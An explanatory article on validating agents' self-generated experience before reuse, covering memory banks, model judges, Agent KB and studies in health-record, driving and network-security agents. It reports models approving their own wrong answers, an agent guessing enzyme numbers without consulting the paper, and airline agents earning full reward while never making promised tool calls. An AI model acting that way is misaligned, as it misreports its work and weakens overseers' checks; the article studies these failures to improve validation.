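# Checking self-generated agent experience before reuse: what validation catches and what it misses

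## How agents reuse their own experience, and how it is checked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database or a code interpreter and reading what they return. The model on its own carries nothing over from one task to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fix its general abilities. Changing either the model or the scaffold can improve the agent's work.

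Many current agents reuse their own earlier work. They keep logs of past runs, or advice and procedures that a model has written from those logs, and consult them when a similar task arrives. Developers also train new versions of a model on its own successful answers. Some of that earlier work is wrong, so most systems check a record before they keep it. If a mistake passes the check, the agent may follow it on a later task.

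### From one run to the next

Agents reuse their experience in much the same way whether it is stored in a memory or used for training. An agent runs a task, and the system around it records the run and sometimes has a model shorten the record. The validator is whatever then decides to keep or discard the record. Records that pass go into a memory bank, from which the agent retrieves material for new tasks, or into a training set. Later runs start from a changed prompt or a changed model, and they produce the next batch of records. Ren and colleagues give a generic procedure for each route, and the two are nearly the same. Each collects a signal, filters or weights it, and then makes an update. They mark the filtering step as optional in both.

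Anthropic sells a version of this loop. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and curates what the agent will remember. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*.

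While playing the video game Pokémon Red, Anthropic's model Claude wrote down the wrong position for a building. It relied on the note, so it kept falling into the same kind of trap and going in circles. The dreaming process later compared the note with the original session log and rewrote it, and Claude got through the level. 杨 (2026) reports this in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). The repair depended on the log, so a system that keeps only its notes could not check them this way.

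### What the agent keeps

An experience record is any stored item that comes out of an agent's own work. The fullest kind is the trajectory, which records one whole run: the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a trajectory more narrowly, as a time-ordered sequence of observation-action pairs, ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩. They assume that raw trajectories contain hallucinations, logical errors and useless attempts.

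A lesson is a short piece of advice that a model writes after reading one or more trajectories, such as "confirm that the file exists before editing it". A skill is a written procedure, often with code, that an agent can load for a type of task. A training example pairs a task with a response, often including the reasoning, in a form a training run can use.

Compressing a trajectory into a lesson makes it easier to retrieve but harder to check. Luo and colleagues count it as an advantage that a lesson separates the useful logic from the noise of the run, but this also removes the evidence behind the lesson. If the agent never opened the policy document, a reader can notice this in the trajectory but not in the lesson, which contains only a confidently worded rule.

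Trajectories, lessons and skills usually return through the prompt. The system retrieves records that resemble the new task and adds their text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Training examples return through the weights, which a training run adjusts to make similar responses more likely. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and more stable. An operator who finds a bad lesson in a memory bank can delete it, although the mistake may already have spread to other records. Removing the effect of one training example from a finished model is harder, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier version.

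### What each validator observes

Most memory systems judge an agent's experience by success signals from the environment, unit tests or benchmark labels, according to *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). ReasoningBank, which stores strategies from an agent's past runs, instead has a language model assess each trajectory. Other validators use agreement or human review. These methods rely on quite different evidence.

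With an answer key, the system checks whether the run's final answer matches a known correct one, but not how the agent reached it. Execution and tests reveal somewhat more. The system runs the agent's code or inspects the state in which the agent left the environment. It can then see whether the code crashes, what it outputs on the inputs the test's author thought of, and whether the required end state is present. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists problems that these checks can miss. A program that runs without errors may still leak memory, ignore unusual cases in the data, apply an inappropriate statistical test or open a security hole that no existing test catches.

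A model judge is a language model that reads the record and decides whether the run succeeded or the advice is correct. It reads the reasoning as well as the result, so it could in principle catch a bad step behind a good answer. Some systems ask the judge for a verdict on each step, though *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that finer feedback takes more resources and leaves more room for the checker's own biases. Unless the system also supplies tools or documents, the judge can check the text only against what it learned in training.

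A system can check an answer by agreement, running the task several times or asking several models and keeping the answer that most of them reach. This measures consistency, which is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Ren and colleagues point out that the method fails when a model is confidently wrong, since repeated attempts may converge on the same mistake. Human reviewers bring in knowledge from outside the system, and a specialist may quickly spot a misused rule. However, Sha and colleagues note that the review bottleneck grows in proportion to what the agents produce.

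Developers often can't choose freely how an agent's experience is checked. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that benchmarks come with answer keys and tests, while real deployments usually have neither when the agent writes to memory. The agent or a closely related model then ends up grading the work.

### Overt failures and subtle flaws

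An overt failure is a flaw visible in the outcome, such as a crash, a wrong final answer or an unfinished task. A subtle flaw is an error in the reasoning, in a rule or in a rule's scope, but the outcome still looks right.

Suppose a shop refunds the full price of anything a customer returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer buys a 40-dollar lamp on 1 March, receives it on 3 March and sends it back on 20 March. The agent handling the case counts 19 days from the purchase, concludes that the return is in time and refunds 40 dollars. The refund is correct, but the agent should have counted from delivery. Any outcome check would have rejected the run if the agent had crashed or refunded nothing, but this run passes because the refund matches the answer key. The agent then stores the lesson "count 30 days from purchase". The next customer also buys a lamp on 1 March, but it takes two weeks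 to arrive, and the customer returns it on 10 April. That is 26 days after delivery and 40 after purchase, so the agent follows its stored lesson and refuses a refund that the shop owes.

Real runs contain such flaws. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) covers 32 runs in which GPT-5 earned the full reward for handling airline customers' requests, although a model judge had flagged a breach of procedure. Inspection confirmed 30 of the 32 flags. In seven runs, the customer had confirmed a transfer or cancellation, but the agent never made the tool call to carry it out. In two, the agent gave the customer incorrect data, such as a fare that contradicted the tool's output.

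### What filtering does to the mix

A flawed record that the validator keeps is a false acceptance, and its likelihood depends on the kind of flaw. Let s, o and f be the shares of sound, overtly failed and subtly flawed records before the check, adding up to 1. Let r be the rate at which the validator wrongly rejects sound records, and let a and b be its false acceptance rates for overt failures and for subtle flaws. The share of kept records that are sound, or retained precision, is then:

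retained precision = s(1 − r) / (s(1 − r) + o·a + f·b)

The numerator is the number of sound records that pass the check, and the denominator is the number of all records that pass. In an invented example to show the mechanism, 600 of 1,000 runs are sound, 300 are overt failures and 100 are subtly flawed, and the validator has r = 5%, a = 5% and b = 80%.

| Kind of record | Before the check | Share that passes | After the check |
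|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 | 95% | 570 |
| Overt failure | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Subtly flawed | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 66.5% | 665 |

The filter keeps 665 records, 95 of them flawed. This is a large improvement, since the flawed share falls from 40% to about 14%, which puts retained precision at about 86%. But subtle flaws now make up about 84% of the flawed records, up from 25% before the check. In general, a check multiplies the ratio of subtle to overt flaws by b/a, which is 16 here. An engineer who samples the kept records and looks only for crashes and wrong answers will therefore find very few flaws and will miss the 80 subtle ones.

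By the same formula, halving b to 40% would lower the flawed share to about 9%, while catching every overt failure (a = 0) would lower it only to about 12%.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, gives an estimate of f in practice because it grades procedure as well as outcome. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule, for instance by acting before they had the necessary evidence. If a memory bank kept every run with the right outcome and no others (r = 0, a = 0, b = 100%), its retained precision would be 667/921, or about 72%. Precision would be lower on harder tasks, since agents broke a rule in 11% of the outcome-complete runs at the easiest level and in 45% at the hardest. Claude Opus 5, which completed the most cases (81.6%), still broke a rule in 36% of those it completed.

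*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) analyzes an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 rejected only 1 of the 55 valid plans, but it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of about 84%. Keeping only the plans it accepted would raise the valid share from 55% to about 59% (54 of 92). GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its rate should not be applied to current models.

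When an agent reuses its records, the ones it keeps influence the next batch. Asadolahi and colleagues model this as e = e₀ + κp, where e is the agent's error rate, e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory bank, p is the share of its trusted memories that are wrong, and κ is the strength of the effect. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, they measured κ at about 0.38. If the two kinds of flaw in the invented example are treated as one (so that e₀ is 40% and the false acceptance rate is 95/400), this value of κ raises the flawed share of the bank from about 14% to about 18%, where it settles. The model is deliberately simple, but it predicts that above a critical value of κ, the bank drifts towards being entirely wrong instead of settling at a tolerable level.

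### Why a model tends to pass its own mistakes

The rate b depends heavily on who does the checking. Suppose a model has learned the mistaken rule that refund periods run from the date of purchase. It will use that rule in its reasoning, and if the same model acts as judge, it will pass the step because it applies the same rule. Asking it to check more carefully does not give it the correct rule.

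Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the key. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. These rates don't rank the models, because the answers were not marked against the truth in the same way for each one. The rates also don't show whether the models favor their own answers or are lenient toward all answers. To separate these explanations, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open-weight models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, both their own and the other models', without being told which model wrote each answer. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and for how easily each model's errors pass in general, all six were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as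 high. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the question again was not enough to fix this, because in 79% of cases the model made the same error or a compatible one.

The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use a judge from a different company. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how far the precision of the accepted solutions exceeded the solver's unaided accuracy. (In the invented example, this gain is 86% minus 60%, or about 26 points.) Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of another model family. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied stronger judges choosing between pairs of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the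 time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), their three votes carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Lu and colleagues tested open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so for the most capable models, switching providers probably helps less than their results suggest.

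The filter in the invented example could add a second judge with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it cuts the remaining subtly flawed records from 80 to 64 but also rejects 28 or 29 sound ones. If it makes exactly the same errors, all 80 remain, each now approved by both judges.

In Asadolahi and colleagues' experiments, the large improvement came from a new source of evidence. They had three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes re-grade the answers in the Haiku memory bank, individually and as a panel, and even unanimous verdicts were correct only 21% of the time. The scores of a checker that consulted retrieved evidence correlated with the truth at 0.76, against 0.29 for the best of the three judges, and its errors were almost unrelated to the original over-grading (a correlation of 0.05, against 0.31). Factual questions suit such a checker because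 the answer usually exists in some document. It would need the text of the shop's policy and the dates of the case to catch the refund mistake, and the stored lesson contains neither.

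## Agent KB: a knowledge base shared between agents

Agent KB is a memory bank for agents built with different software. In *AGENT KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) filled it with about 9,500 records and tested it with six language models on general research questions and software repair. Sharing spreads mistakes as well as good advice, since an agent may follow a bad record from another agent's work. The paper's appendices include prompts, sample records and error counts, which let readers trace where the checking happens and where it stops.

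### How a record comes about

Formally, a record is a tuple ⟨π, γ, S, C, R⟩, where π is the problem pattern, γ the goal, S the sequence of solution steps (sometimes with the failures seen along the way), C the context, such as the domain and difficulty, and R a set of links to related records. The goal and context are optional, and the tested version leaves out the links. The template for stored records is simpler, with one field each for the question, the agent's plan and the "agent experience", a lesson of a few sentences. It has no field for the evidence behind the lesson or how often it has worked.

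In the main text, Tang and colleagues describe a process that starts from logs of successful and failed runs. People read some of the failed logs, note recurring mistakes such as a wrong tool or a missing precondition, and write corrections. These become worked examples in a prompt. A model then receives a task, a cleaned-up log and the examples, and writes a new record in the same format.

The appendix's prompt for general tasks gives the model a question and its correct answer, but no log. The model has to simulate how an agent would plan the work, make up a realistic way for the agent to fail, and write general guidelines that would help on similar tasks without giving away the answer. A record made this way contains an imagined plan and advice against an imagined mistake. At least one printed record comes from a real log, but Tang and colleagues don't say what proportion of the records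 do.

For software, the prompt has the model compare faulty code with a corrected version and write ten precautions. The sources and their record counts are as follows:

| Source | Kind of task | Tasks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 1,266 | 1,266 |
| MultiHopRAG | Combining facts from several documents | 2,556 | 2,556 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level exam questions | 3,000 | 2,000 |
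| WebWalkerQA | Answering questions by navigating websites | 680 | 680 |
| RepoClassBench | Writing classes for existing software | 100 | 1,000 |
| SWE-Gym-Raw | Fixing bugs | 100 | 1,000 |
| RepoEval | Completing code | 100 | 1,000 |

The 6,502 records from the top four sources serve the general questions, and the other 3,000 serve software repair.

### What the checks cover

The paper describes a test only for the hand-written records. Three computer science students read logs from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They looked for runs that reached the correct answer by a sensible route, tried to repair failed runs using what had worked elsewhere, and wrote up the patterns as instructions. They gave each instruction to an agent as an example on similar GAIA tasks and kept the 80 that performed best. In a more general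 description in the same appendix, each record is tested on the original task and kept if it solves the task or significantly improves performance.

This is an outcome check, so an instruction that leads to the right answer for a wrong reason would pass. Tang and colleagues don't say how many candidates the students wrote, how many tasks each was tested on, or how well a record had to perform to be included in the final 80. The answers to GAIA's test set aren't public, so the students probably studied tasks from the validation set, which Tang and colleagues later used to score the system.

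The 80 records then served as examples for generating the rest. The appendix specifies no check on these later records; the model writes each one and the system stores it. The counts are consistent with this. Three of the four general sources produced exactly as many records as they had tasks, and the three software sources produced exactly ten per task. The fourth general source, Humanity's Last Exam, produced fewer because Tang and colleagues left out tasks that were not purely text. A filter that discarded bad records would normally make the counts fall short, unless the system replaced each discarded record.

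A record with a simulated plan has no outcome to check. The prompt includes the correct answer, which helps the model write sensible advice, but no agent follows that advice to see whether it leads to the answer.

Cost may be part of the reason. Generating the database for GAIA cost about $11 in model fees, while running the plain agent once on GAIA's 165 validation tasks cost about $84, or 51 cents per task. At that rate, trying each of the 6,502 general records on a single task would cost about $3,300, some 300 times as much as generating them.

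### How agents use the records

In Agent KB, an execution agent does the task, while a student agent and a teacher agent look up records and turn them into advice. Before the work starts, the student agent identifies the key features of the question, retrieves similar records and adapts their workflows into a plan, which the execution agent carries out. The teacher agent then reads a summary of the run, identifies what seems to have gone wrong and why, retrieves records that match those steps, and writes corrections. The execution agent tries again with the corrections in its prompt.

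By default, each lookup returns three records, ranked by shared words and similarity of meaning, weighted equally. Neither measure reflects whether the advice is correct. One formula in the appendix also multiplies the score by Success(E), and another by Precision(E), but Tang and colleagues define neither term. The retrieval prompt for software specifies patches that passed their tests, but the record template has no field for test results.

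An example in the appendix follows one question through all of these steps. The task is to find the catalogue numbers of two chemicals used to test for sweet potato viruses in a 2016 paper from Uganda. The student agent retrieved a record about genes in bacterial viruses, which advised mapping the experimental design to logical variables. The execution agent's answer listed the same number twice. The teacher agent then retrieved a record about peptides, worked out that the question concerned enzymes, and told the execution agent to find the enzymes in the paper's methods section and look up their numbers. On the second try, the execution agent returned two different numbers. Tang and colleagues present the case as a successful correction.

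In its printed reasoning, the agent wrote that it "suspected" which two enzymes laboratories use most, named them, and supplied their numbers itself. The example doesn't show the agent opening the paper or the enzyme database between the new plan and the answer. A check against an answer key would pass this run, and if the system stored it, a later agent could learn that guessing the usual enzymes is good enough.

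### Benchmark results

Tang and colleagues compared agents with and without Agent KB on GAIA at one, two and three attempts. With more than one attempt, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so scores rise even when the agent has learned nothing. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real software issues, and an agent solves an issue if its repair passes the project's tests. In the SWE-bench results below, agents had up to 50 steps per task.

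| Benchmark and model | Attempts | Without Agent KB | With Agent KB | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 55.15% | 61.21% | +6.06 |
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 2 | 61.82% | 67.27% | +5.45 |
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 3 | 68.48% | 73.94% | +5.46 |
| GAIA, Claude 3.7 | 1 | 58.79% | 65.45% | +6.66 |
| GAIA, Claude 3.7 | 2 | 63.64% | 69.70% | +6.06 |
| GAIA, Claude 3.7 | 3 | 72.73% | 75.15% | +2.42 |
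| GAIA, o3-mini | 1 | 32.12% | 29.09% | −3.03 |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 24.33% | 28.33% | +4.00 |
| SWE-bench Lite, Claude 3.7 | 1 | 30.00% | 46.67% | +16.67 |
| SWE-bench Lite, o3-mini | 1 | 23.00% | 31.67% | +8.67 |

Most of the models improved, though o3-mini got worse on GAIA while improving on software tasks. The paper's larger gains compare scores from different numbers of attempts. For instance, the 18.79-point gain for GPT-4.1 on GAIA compares three attempts with Agent KB to one attempt without it. On SWE-bench Lite, Tang and colleagues report scores for two and three attempts with Agent KB, but not without it.

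Even the one-attempt comparison is not quite equal. With Agent KB, the execution agent works through the task twice, with feedback in between, and only the second answer counts, while the plain agent works through it once. That feedback is produced without knowledge of the correct answer. For the two-attempt scores, however, the system uses the answer key to select the tasks that the agent got wrong and retries only those. Tang and colleagues cite results from this setup as evidence that a model can usefully criticise its own work, but the hardest part of that is noticing that an answer is wrong, and the system used the answer key to do it.

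Agent KB's ablations remove one component at a time, which helps separate the effect of the records from the effect of a second try. All of them use GPT-4.1 on GAIA with one attempt.

| Setup | Score | Tasks solved (of 165) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 55.15% | 91 |
| Full Agent KB | 61.21% | 101 |
| No student agent | 59.39% | 98 |
| No teacher agent | 59.39% | 98 |
| No initial reasoning about the task or log | 60.00% | 99 |
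| No retrieval of records | 57.58% | 95 |
| Retrieved records used without adaptation | 55.15% | 91 |

Without any stored records, the system still solved four more tasks than the plain agent. The records therefore account for about six of the ten extra tasks. When the system passed on the retrieved records unchanged, the whole gain disappeared. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the step where a model reads a record and decides what applies to the current task. That step may also repair or drop bad advice, in which case it serves as an unintended second check. But the runs differ by only a few tasks and involve a good deal of randomness, so the ranking of the components is uncertain.

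The score also rose with the number of records. It was 56.97% with 100 randomly chosen records, about the same as with no retrieval, and 58.79% with 500.

### Equal scores and equal correctness

Tang and colleagues also compared automatic records with the students' hand-written ones. On GAIA, agents scored 76.97% with the hand-written records and 75.15% with the automatic ones, a difference of three tasks. They conclude that automatic generation can match manual work. The 75.15% comes from Claude 3.7 with three attempts, so it isn't comparable to the 55.15% baseline in the same table, which comes from GPT-4.1 with one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, agents scored 51.00% with the automatic records, but the paper reports 55.67% for the hand-written ones in one place and 44.00% in another, so it is unclear which set did better.

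This is a fair argument for automatic records if the only goal is a higher GAIA score, but it doesn't show that they are as accurate as the hand-written ones.

A benchmark score measures the net effect of a memory bank, so a bank that corrects ten errors and causes none scores the same as one that corrects 25 and causes 15. Many records are also never retrieved. At three records per lookup and two lookups per attempt, three attempts at 165 tasks can retrieve at most 2,970 different records, fewer than half of the 6,502. A false rule among the rest has no effect on the score. A false rule that the agent does retrieve may also do no harm on that task, as when the refund agent in the earlier example counted from the wrong date and still paid the right amount.

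The hand-written records aren't a standard of correctness either, since the students chose them by benchmark performance. Comparing accuracy would require sampling both sets and checking each piece of advice, including the conditions under which it holds. Tang and colleagues report no such review, so it is unknown what fraction of the records Agent KB retains are correct.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

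Tang and colleagues break down the GAIA results by task. GPT-4.1 failed 49 tasks both with and without Agent KB. Agent KB corrected 25 errors and introduced 15 new ones, a net gain of ten tasks. With Claude 3.7, 46 errors remained, and Agent KB corrected 22 and introduced 11.

With Agent KB, both models failed some tasks they had solved on their own. GPT-4.1 lost 15 of 91, or about one in six, and Claude 3.7 lost about one in nine. If Agent KB had no effect, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4.1's 25 gains to 15 losses about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Claude 3.7's 22 to 11 about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement as a whole, because several models show similar gains.

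The cause of the new errors is unknown. Tang and colleagues sorted the errors by hand into six categories, and the totals fell in several of them, including retrieval errors with GPT-4.1 (from 24 to 20) and reasoning errors with Claude 3.7 (from 13 to 8). But these categories describe what went wrong in a run, not what caused it. A flawed record could have misled the agent, but so could a sound record that didn't fit the task or a mistaken diagnosis by the teacher agent. The system also revises every first answer, whether or not it was correct, so it can lead the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some of the 15 tasks may have gone differently the second time by chance. Rerunning them with and without the retrieved records would narrow down the possible causes. Experiments in other fields have measured the harm from flawed records directly, by controlling what goes into the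 memory bank.

### A rule that fits one file

Tang and colleagues write in their limitations section that existing checks can filter out obvious failures, but subtler reasoning flaws and domain-specific quirks may still get through. One of their sample records contains such a flaw.

The task is to calculate the distance between the first two atoms listed in a file from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and give it in angstroms, rounded to the nearest picometer. The logged run answered 1.46, while the answer key has 1.456. The record written from this run tells agents to keep three decimal places when a task requires rounding to the nearest picometer. But an angstrom is 100 picometers, so the nearest picometer means two decimal places, and 1.46 was correct for the question as worded. The record's rule is false because the answer key was wrong, and checking the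 record against the same key would confirm the rule.

In the paper's opening figure, an agent attempting this task without Agent KB reads the wrong lines and reports 0.961 Å. With Agent KB, the agent follows a stored rule to use only lines marked ATOM, ignoring those marked HETATM or ANISOU, and to check that the result is a normal length for the bond between an amino acid's nitrogen (N) and the neighbouring carbon (CA). It reports 1.456 Å, which matches the key.

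Under this rule, skipping ANISOU lines never loses an atom, because each one contains only extra data about the thermal motion of an atom the file has already listed. Skipping HETATM lines is riskier, because they list some parts of the protein itself as well as water and other small molecules. The archive's format guide, wwPDB's *Heterogen Section (updated)*, requires HETATM lines for any component of a protein chain that is neither a standard amino acid nor marked as unknown.

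Selenomethionine is a common case. It is the amino acid methionine with selenium in place of sulfur, and researchers often build it into a protein to help work out its structure, as Proteopedia's *Selenomethionine* explains. According to RCSB PDB's *SELENOMETHIONINE* page, 10,165 archive entries have it within a chain.

Suppose, as an invented illustration and not a failure that Tang and colleagues observed, that an agent gets the same task for a protein whose chain begins with selenomethionine. Leaving out hydrogen atoms and ANISOU lines, the list of atoms would start like this:

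| Position | Marked as | Atom | Part of the chain | Under the stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HETATM | N | Selenomethionine | Skipped |
| 2 | HETATM | CA | Selenomethionine | Skipped |
| 3–8 | HETATM | Six others | Selenomethionine | Skipped |
| 9 | ATOM | N | Alanine | Taken as the first atom |
| 10 | ATOM | CA | Alanine | Taken as the second atom |

The agent measures the distance between the ninth and tenth atoms instead of the first and second. The program runs without an error, and the bond-length check passes because the agent has measured the right kind of bond in the wrong amino acid. These bonds differ only slightly in length. For example, the sample coordinates in wwPDB's *PDB FORMAT Version 2.3* give 1.460 Å, 1.445 Å and 1.425 Å for three amino acids. The result would therefore look normal but could be off by a picometer or more, enough to make it wrong at the precision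 the task asks for. On a different task, such as counting the amino acids in a chain, the rule would fail if selenomethionine appeared anywhere in the chain.

A structural biologist would probably know to look out for this, since even specialised programs handle it differently. In the support thread *Haddock2.4 error*, a program that models how molecules bind rejected a file because it listed selenomethionine under HETATM. MODELLER, another modelling program, automatically converted such lines to ordinary methionine. Its maintainer, Webb, agreed to make the conversion optional after a user pointed out that other programs don't do it and that the difference causes confusion.

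If someone traced a wrong distance back to the stored rule, they would have to remove the rule themselves. Tang and colleagues state that Agent KB has no version control and no systematic way to retire old records. An appendix describes a pruning formula in which a record's value decays the longer it goes unused, but the tested system does not update a record's quality according to how well it works. Even with the formula, a wrong rule that agents retrieve often could stay in the knowledge base indefinitely, because each use restarts the decay. The formula also has a term for the impact of each use, which might count against a wrong rule, but the term is undefined.

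## Memory banks of past runs in health records, driving and network security

Tang and colleagues did not vary how strictly Agent KB checks its records, so their scores can't show how much checking helps. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) did vary this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They gave each of three agents a starting memory, changed only the rule for storing new runs, and compared the results. Each record is a run rather than a lesson, and pairs a task with what the agent produced. When a new task arrives, the agent sees the most similar records as worked examples.

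### Three agents and four storage rules

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing and running code. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds from a description of the car's state and surroundings. CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic between connected devices and picks one of 34 labels, nearly all of them types of attack. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in the main experiments.

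| Agent | Tasks | Starting records | Examples per task | A run counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 2,392 | 100 | 4 | its answer contains the known correct one |
| AgentDriver | 2,000 | 180 | 1 | its path is on average less than 2.5 from the true path |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 1,200 | 100 | 3 | its answer contains the correct label |

The paper gives no unit for the 2.5, though distances in this kind of driving test are normally in metres.

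Under the fixed-memory rule, the agent keeps its starting records and adds none. A second rule stores every run, and a third stores only the runs that a language model approves. The strictest rule stores only runs whose output matches the ground truth. Xiong and colleagues call this rule human evaluation, but they used this comparison to simulate the human.

The model's approval takes a different form for each agent. For AgentDriver, a model judge reads the situation and the predicted path. Its instructions require only that the path generally head towards the goal, stay on drivable ground and avoid collisions. For CIC-IoT Agent, a judge reads the measurements and the proposed label. EHRAgent has no separate judge. The system keeps a run if the agent ended it with the word TERMINATE, which the agent is instructed to write when everything is done. This check can remove runs that the agent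 did not mark as done, but it can't remove a wrong answer if the agent ended the run with TERMINATE.

### What the checks were worth

| Storage rule | EHRAgent | Records at end | AgentDriver | Records at end | CIC-IoT Agent | Records at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% | 100 | 40.53% | 180 | 60.25% | 100 |
| Store everything | 13.04% | 2,411 | 32.48% | 2,125 | 60.00% | 1,300 |
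| Store what a model approves | 31.35% | 1,881 | 37.03% | 1,161 | 60.67% | 1,083 |
| Store what matches ground truth | 38.86% | 1,012 | 50.94% | 1,178 | 63.33% | 860 |

The model judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's score compared with fixed memory. For AgentDriver, the judge was better than no check but still left the agent 3.5 points below fixed memory, while the strict rule put it ten points above. On network traffic, the rules hardly differed. The first three in the table are within eight tasks of one another, and even the strict rule's lead of 37 tasks over fixed memory could be partly due to chance.

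The sizes of the memory banks allow a rough estimate of how many wrong runs the model let in. CIC-IoT Agent ended the strict condition with 760 new records, which is exactly 63.33% of its 1,200 tasks, so the bank gained one record per correct run. Under the model's approval, the banks gained many more records than there were correct runs:

| Agent | New records the model approved | Correct runs | Wrong records, at least |
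|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 1,781 | 750 | 1,031 (58%) |
| AgentDriver | 981 | 741 | 240 (24%) |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 983 | 728 | 255 (26%) |

These are minimums, calculated as if the model approved every correct run. Each correct run it rejected would mean one more wrong record among those it kept.

EHRAgent improved even though most of its new records were wrong. Dropping roughly a quarter of the runs, presumably those the agent had not finished, closed 18 points of the 26-point gap between storing everything and applying the strict rule. Obvious failures therefore caused much of the harm in this case. The wrong records that remained may still have helped, since the agent can learn table names and how to join the tables from a query that selects the wrong patients.

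New records could hurt AgentDriver more than EHRAgent because AgentDriver's starting memory held true paths and it retrieves only one example per task. Each new record it retrieves therefore replaces a better one. EHRAgent retrieves four examples and can compare them. This explanation fits the scores, but Xiong and colleagues did not test it, for instance by giving AgentDriver more examples.

### What counts as a flaw in each field

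Even the strict rule checks only the outcome, so in these figures "wrong" means only that a run's outcome was wrong. The errors this misses vary by field. The examples below are invented, except where they follow from a rule's wording.

Suppose a clinician asks EHRAgent how many patients received a certain antibiotic during a stay for pneumonia. The agent's code matches prescriptions to diagnoses by patient instead of by hospital stay, so it also counts people who received the drug on some other visit. The query passes the lenient rule because the code runs, prints a number, and the agent writes TERMINATE. The strict rule checks the number against an answer key, which would normally catch the mistake. But if nobody in the database happened to receive this drug on another visit, the number is right and the query passes that rule too. When the next clinician asks about a more common drug, the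 agent copies the query and gets the wrong count.

Driving has no single right answer, so a predicted path is scored by its average distance from the path the car really took. A path that drifts an average of 2.4 metres sideways, far enough to put the car in the next lane, falls just inside the threshold. A path that stays in the correct lane but lags an average of 2.6 metres behind the real car fails, though a passenger would hardly notice the difference. The model judge was told to look at direction, drivable ground and collisions, so some of the 240 or more "wrong" paths it approved may be acceptable driving by those criteria. They are still poor examples for an agent whose score depends on distance.

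For network traffic, the strict rule searches the agent's answer for the name of the correct label. The labels include DoS-TCP_Flood, a denial-of-service attack that floods its target from one source, and DDoS-TCP_Flood, a distributed version that uses many. Because the second name contains the first, a literal search would accept "DDoS-TCP_Flood" when the correct label is "DoS-TCP_Flood", and the bank would keep a run that confuses the two. The paper does not report whether this happened. A run can also reach the right label by bad reasoning. An agent that takes a high packet rate as proof of many sources will be right about some distributed attacks, but its stored explanation will mislead it about the next single-source flood.

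### How one stored error becomes many

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the recorded output, a pattern they call experience following. For EHRAgent, they measured task similarity by comparing numerical representations of the text, and output similarity with a tool for detecting plagiarised code. As a memory bank grows, the agent finds a near match for its task more often, and its outputs become more similar to those it retrieves. Experience following also appeared when AgentDriver ran on the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

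A memory bank lets an agent copy a good past solution instead of working out a new one, but the agent also copies mistakes. If the system then stores the new run, the bank holds the same mistake twice, and the agent is more likely to retrieve it on a later task of the same kind. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

Validation can determine whether a flaw keeps spreading through the memory bank. Suppose m later tasks retrieve a flawed record, the agent repeats the flaw with probability q, and the validator keeps the resulting run with probability b. One flawed record then produces m × q × b new ones on average. With invented values of m = 5, q = 0.5 and b = 0.8, each flawed record leads to two more, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 after three rounds of copying. If b is 0.3 instead, each leads to only 0.75 more on average, and the total levels off at four. For subtle flaws, b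 is likely to be high, because the copy contains the same mistake that the validator has already missed once.

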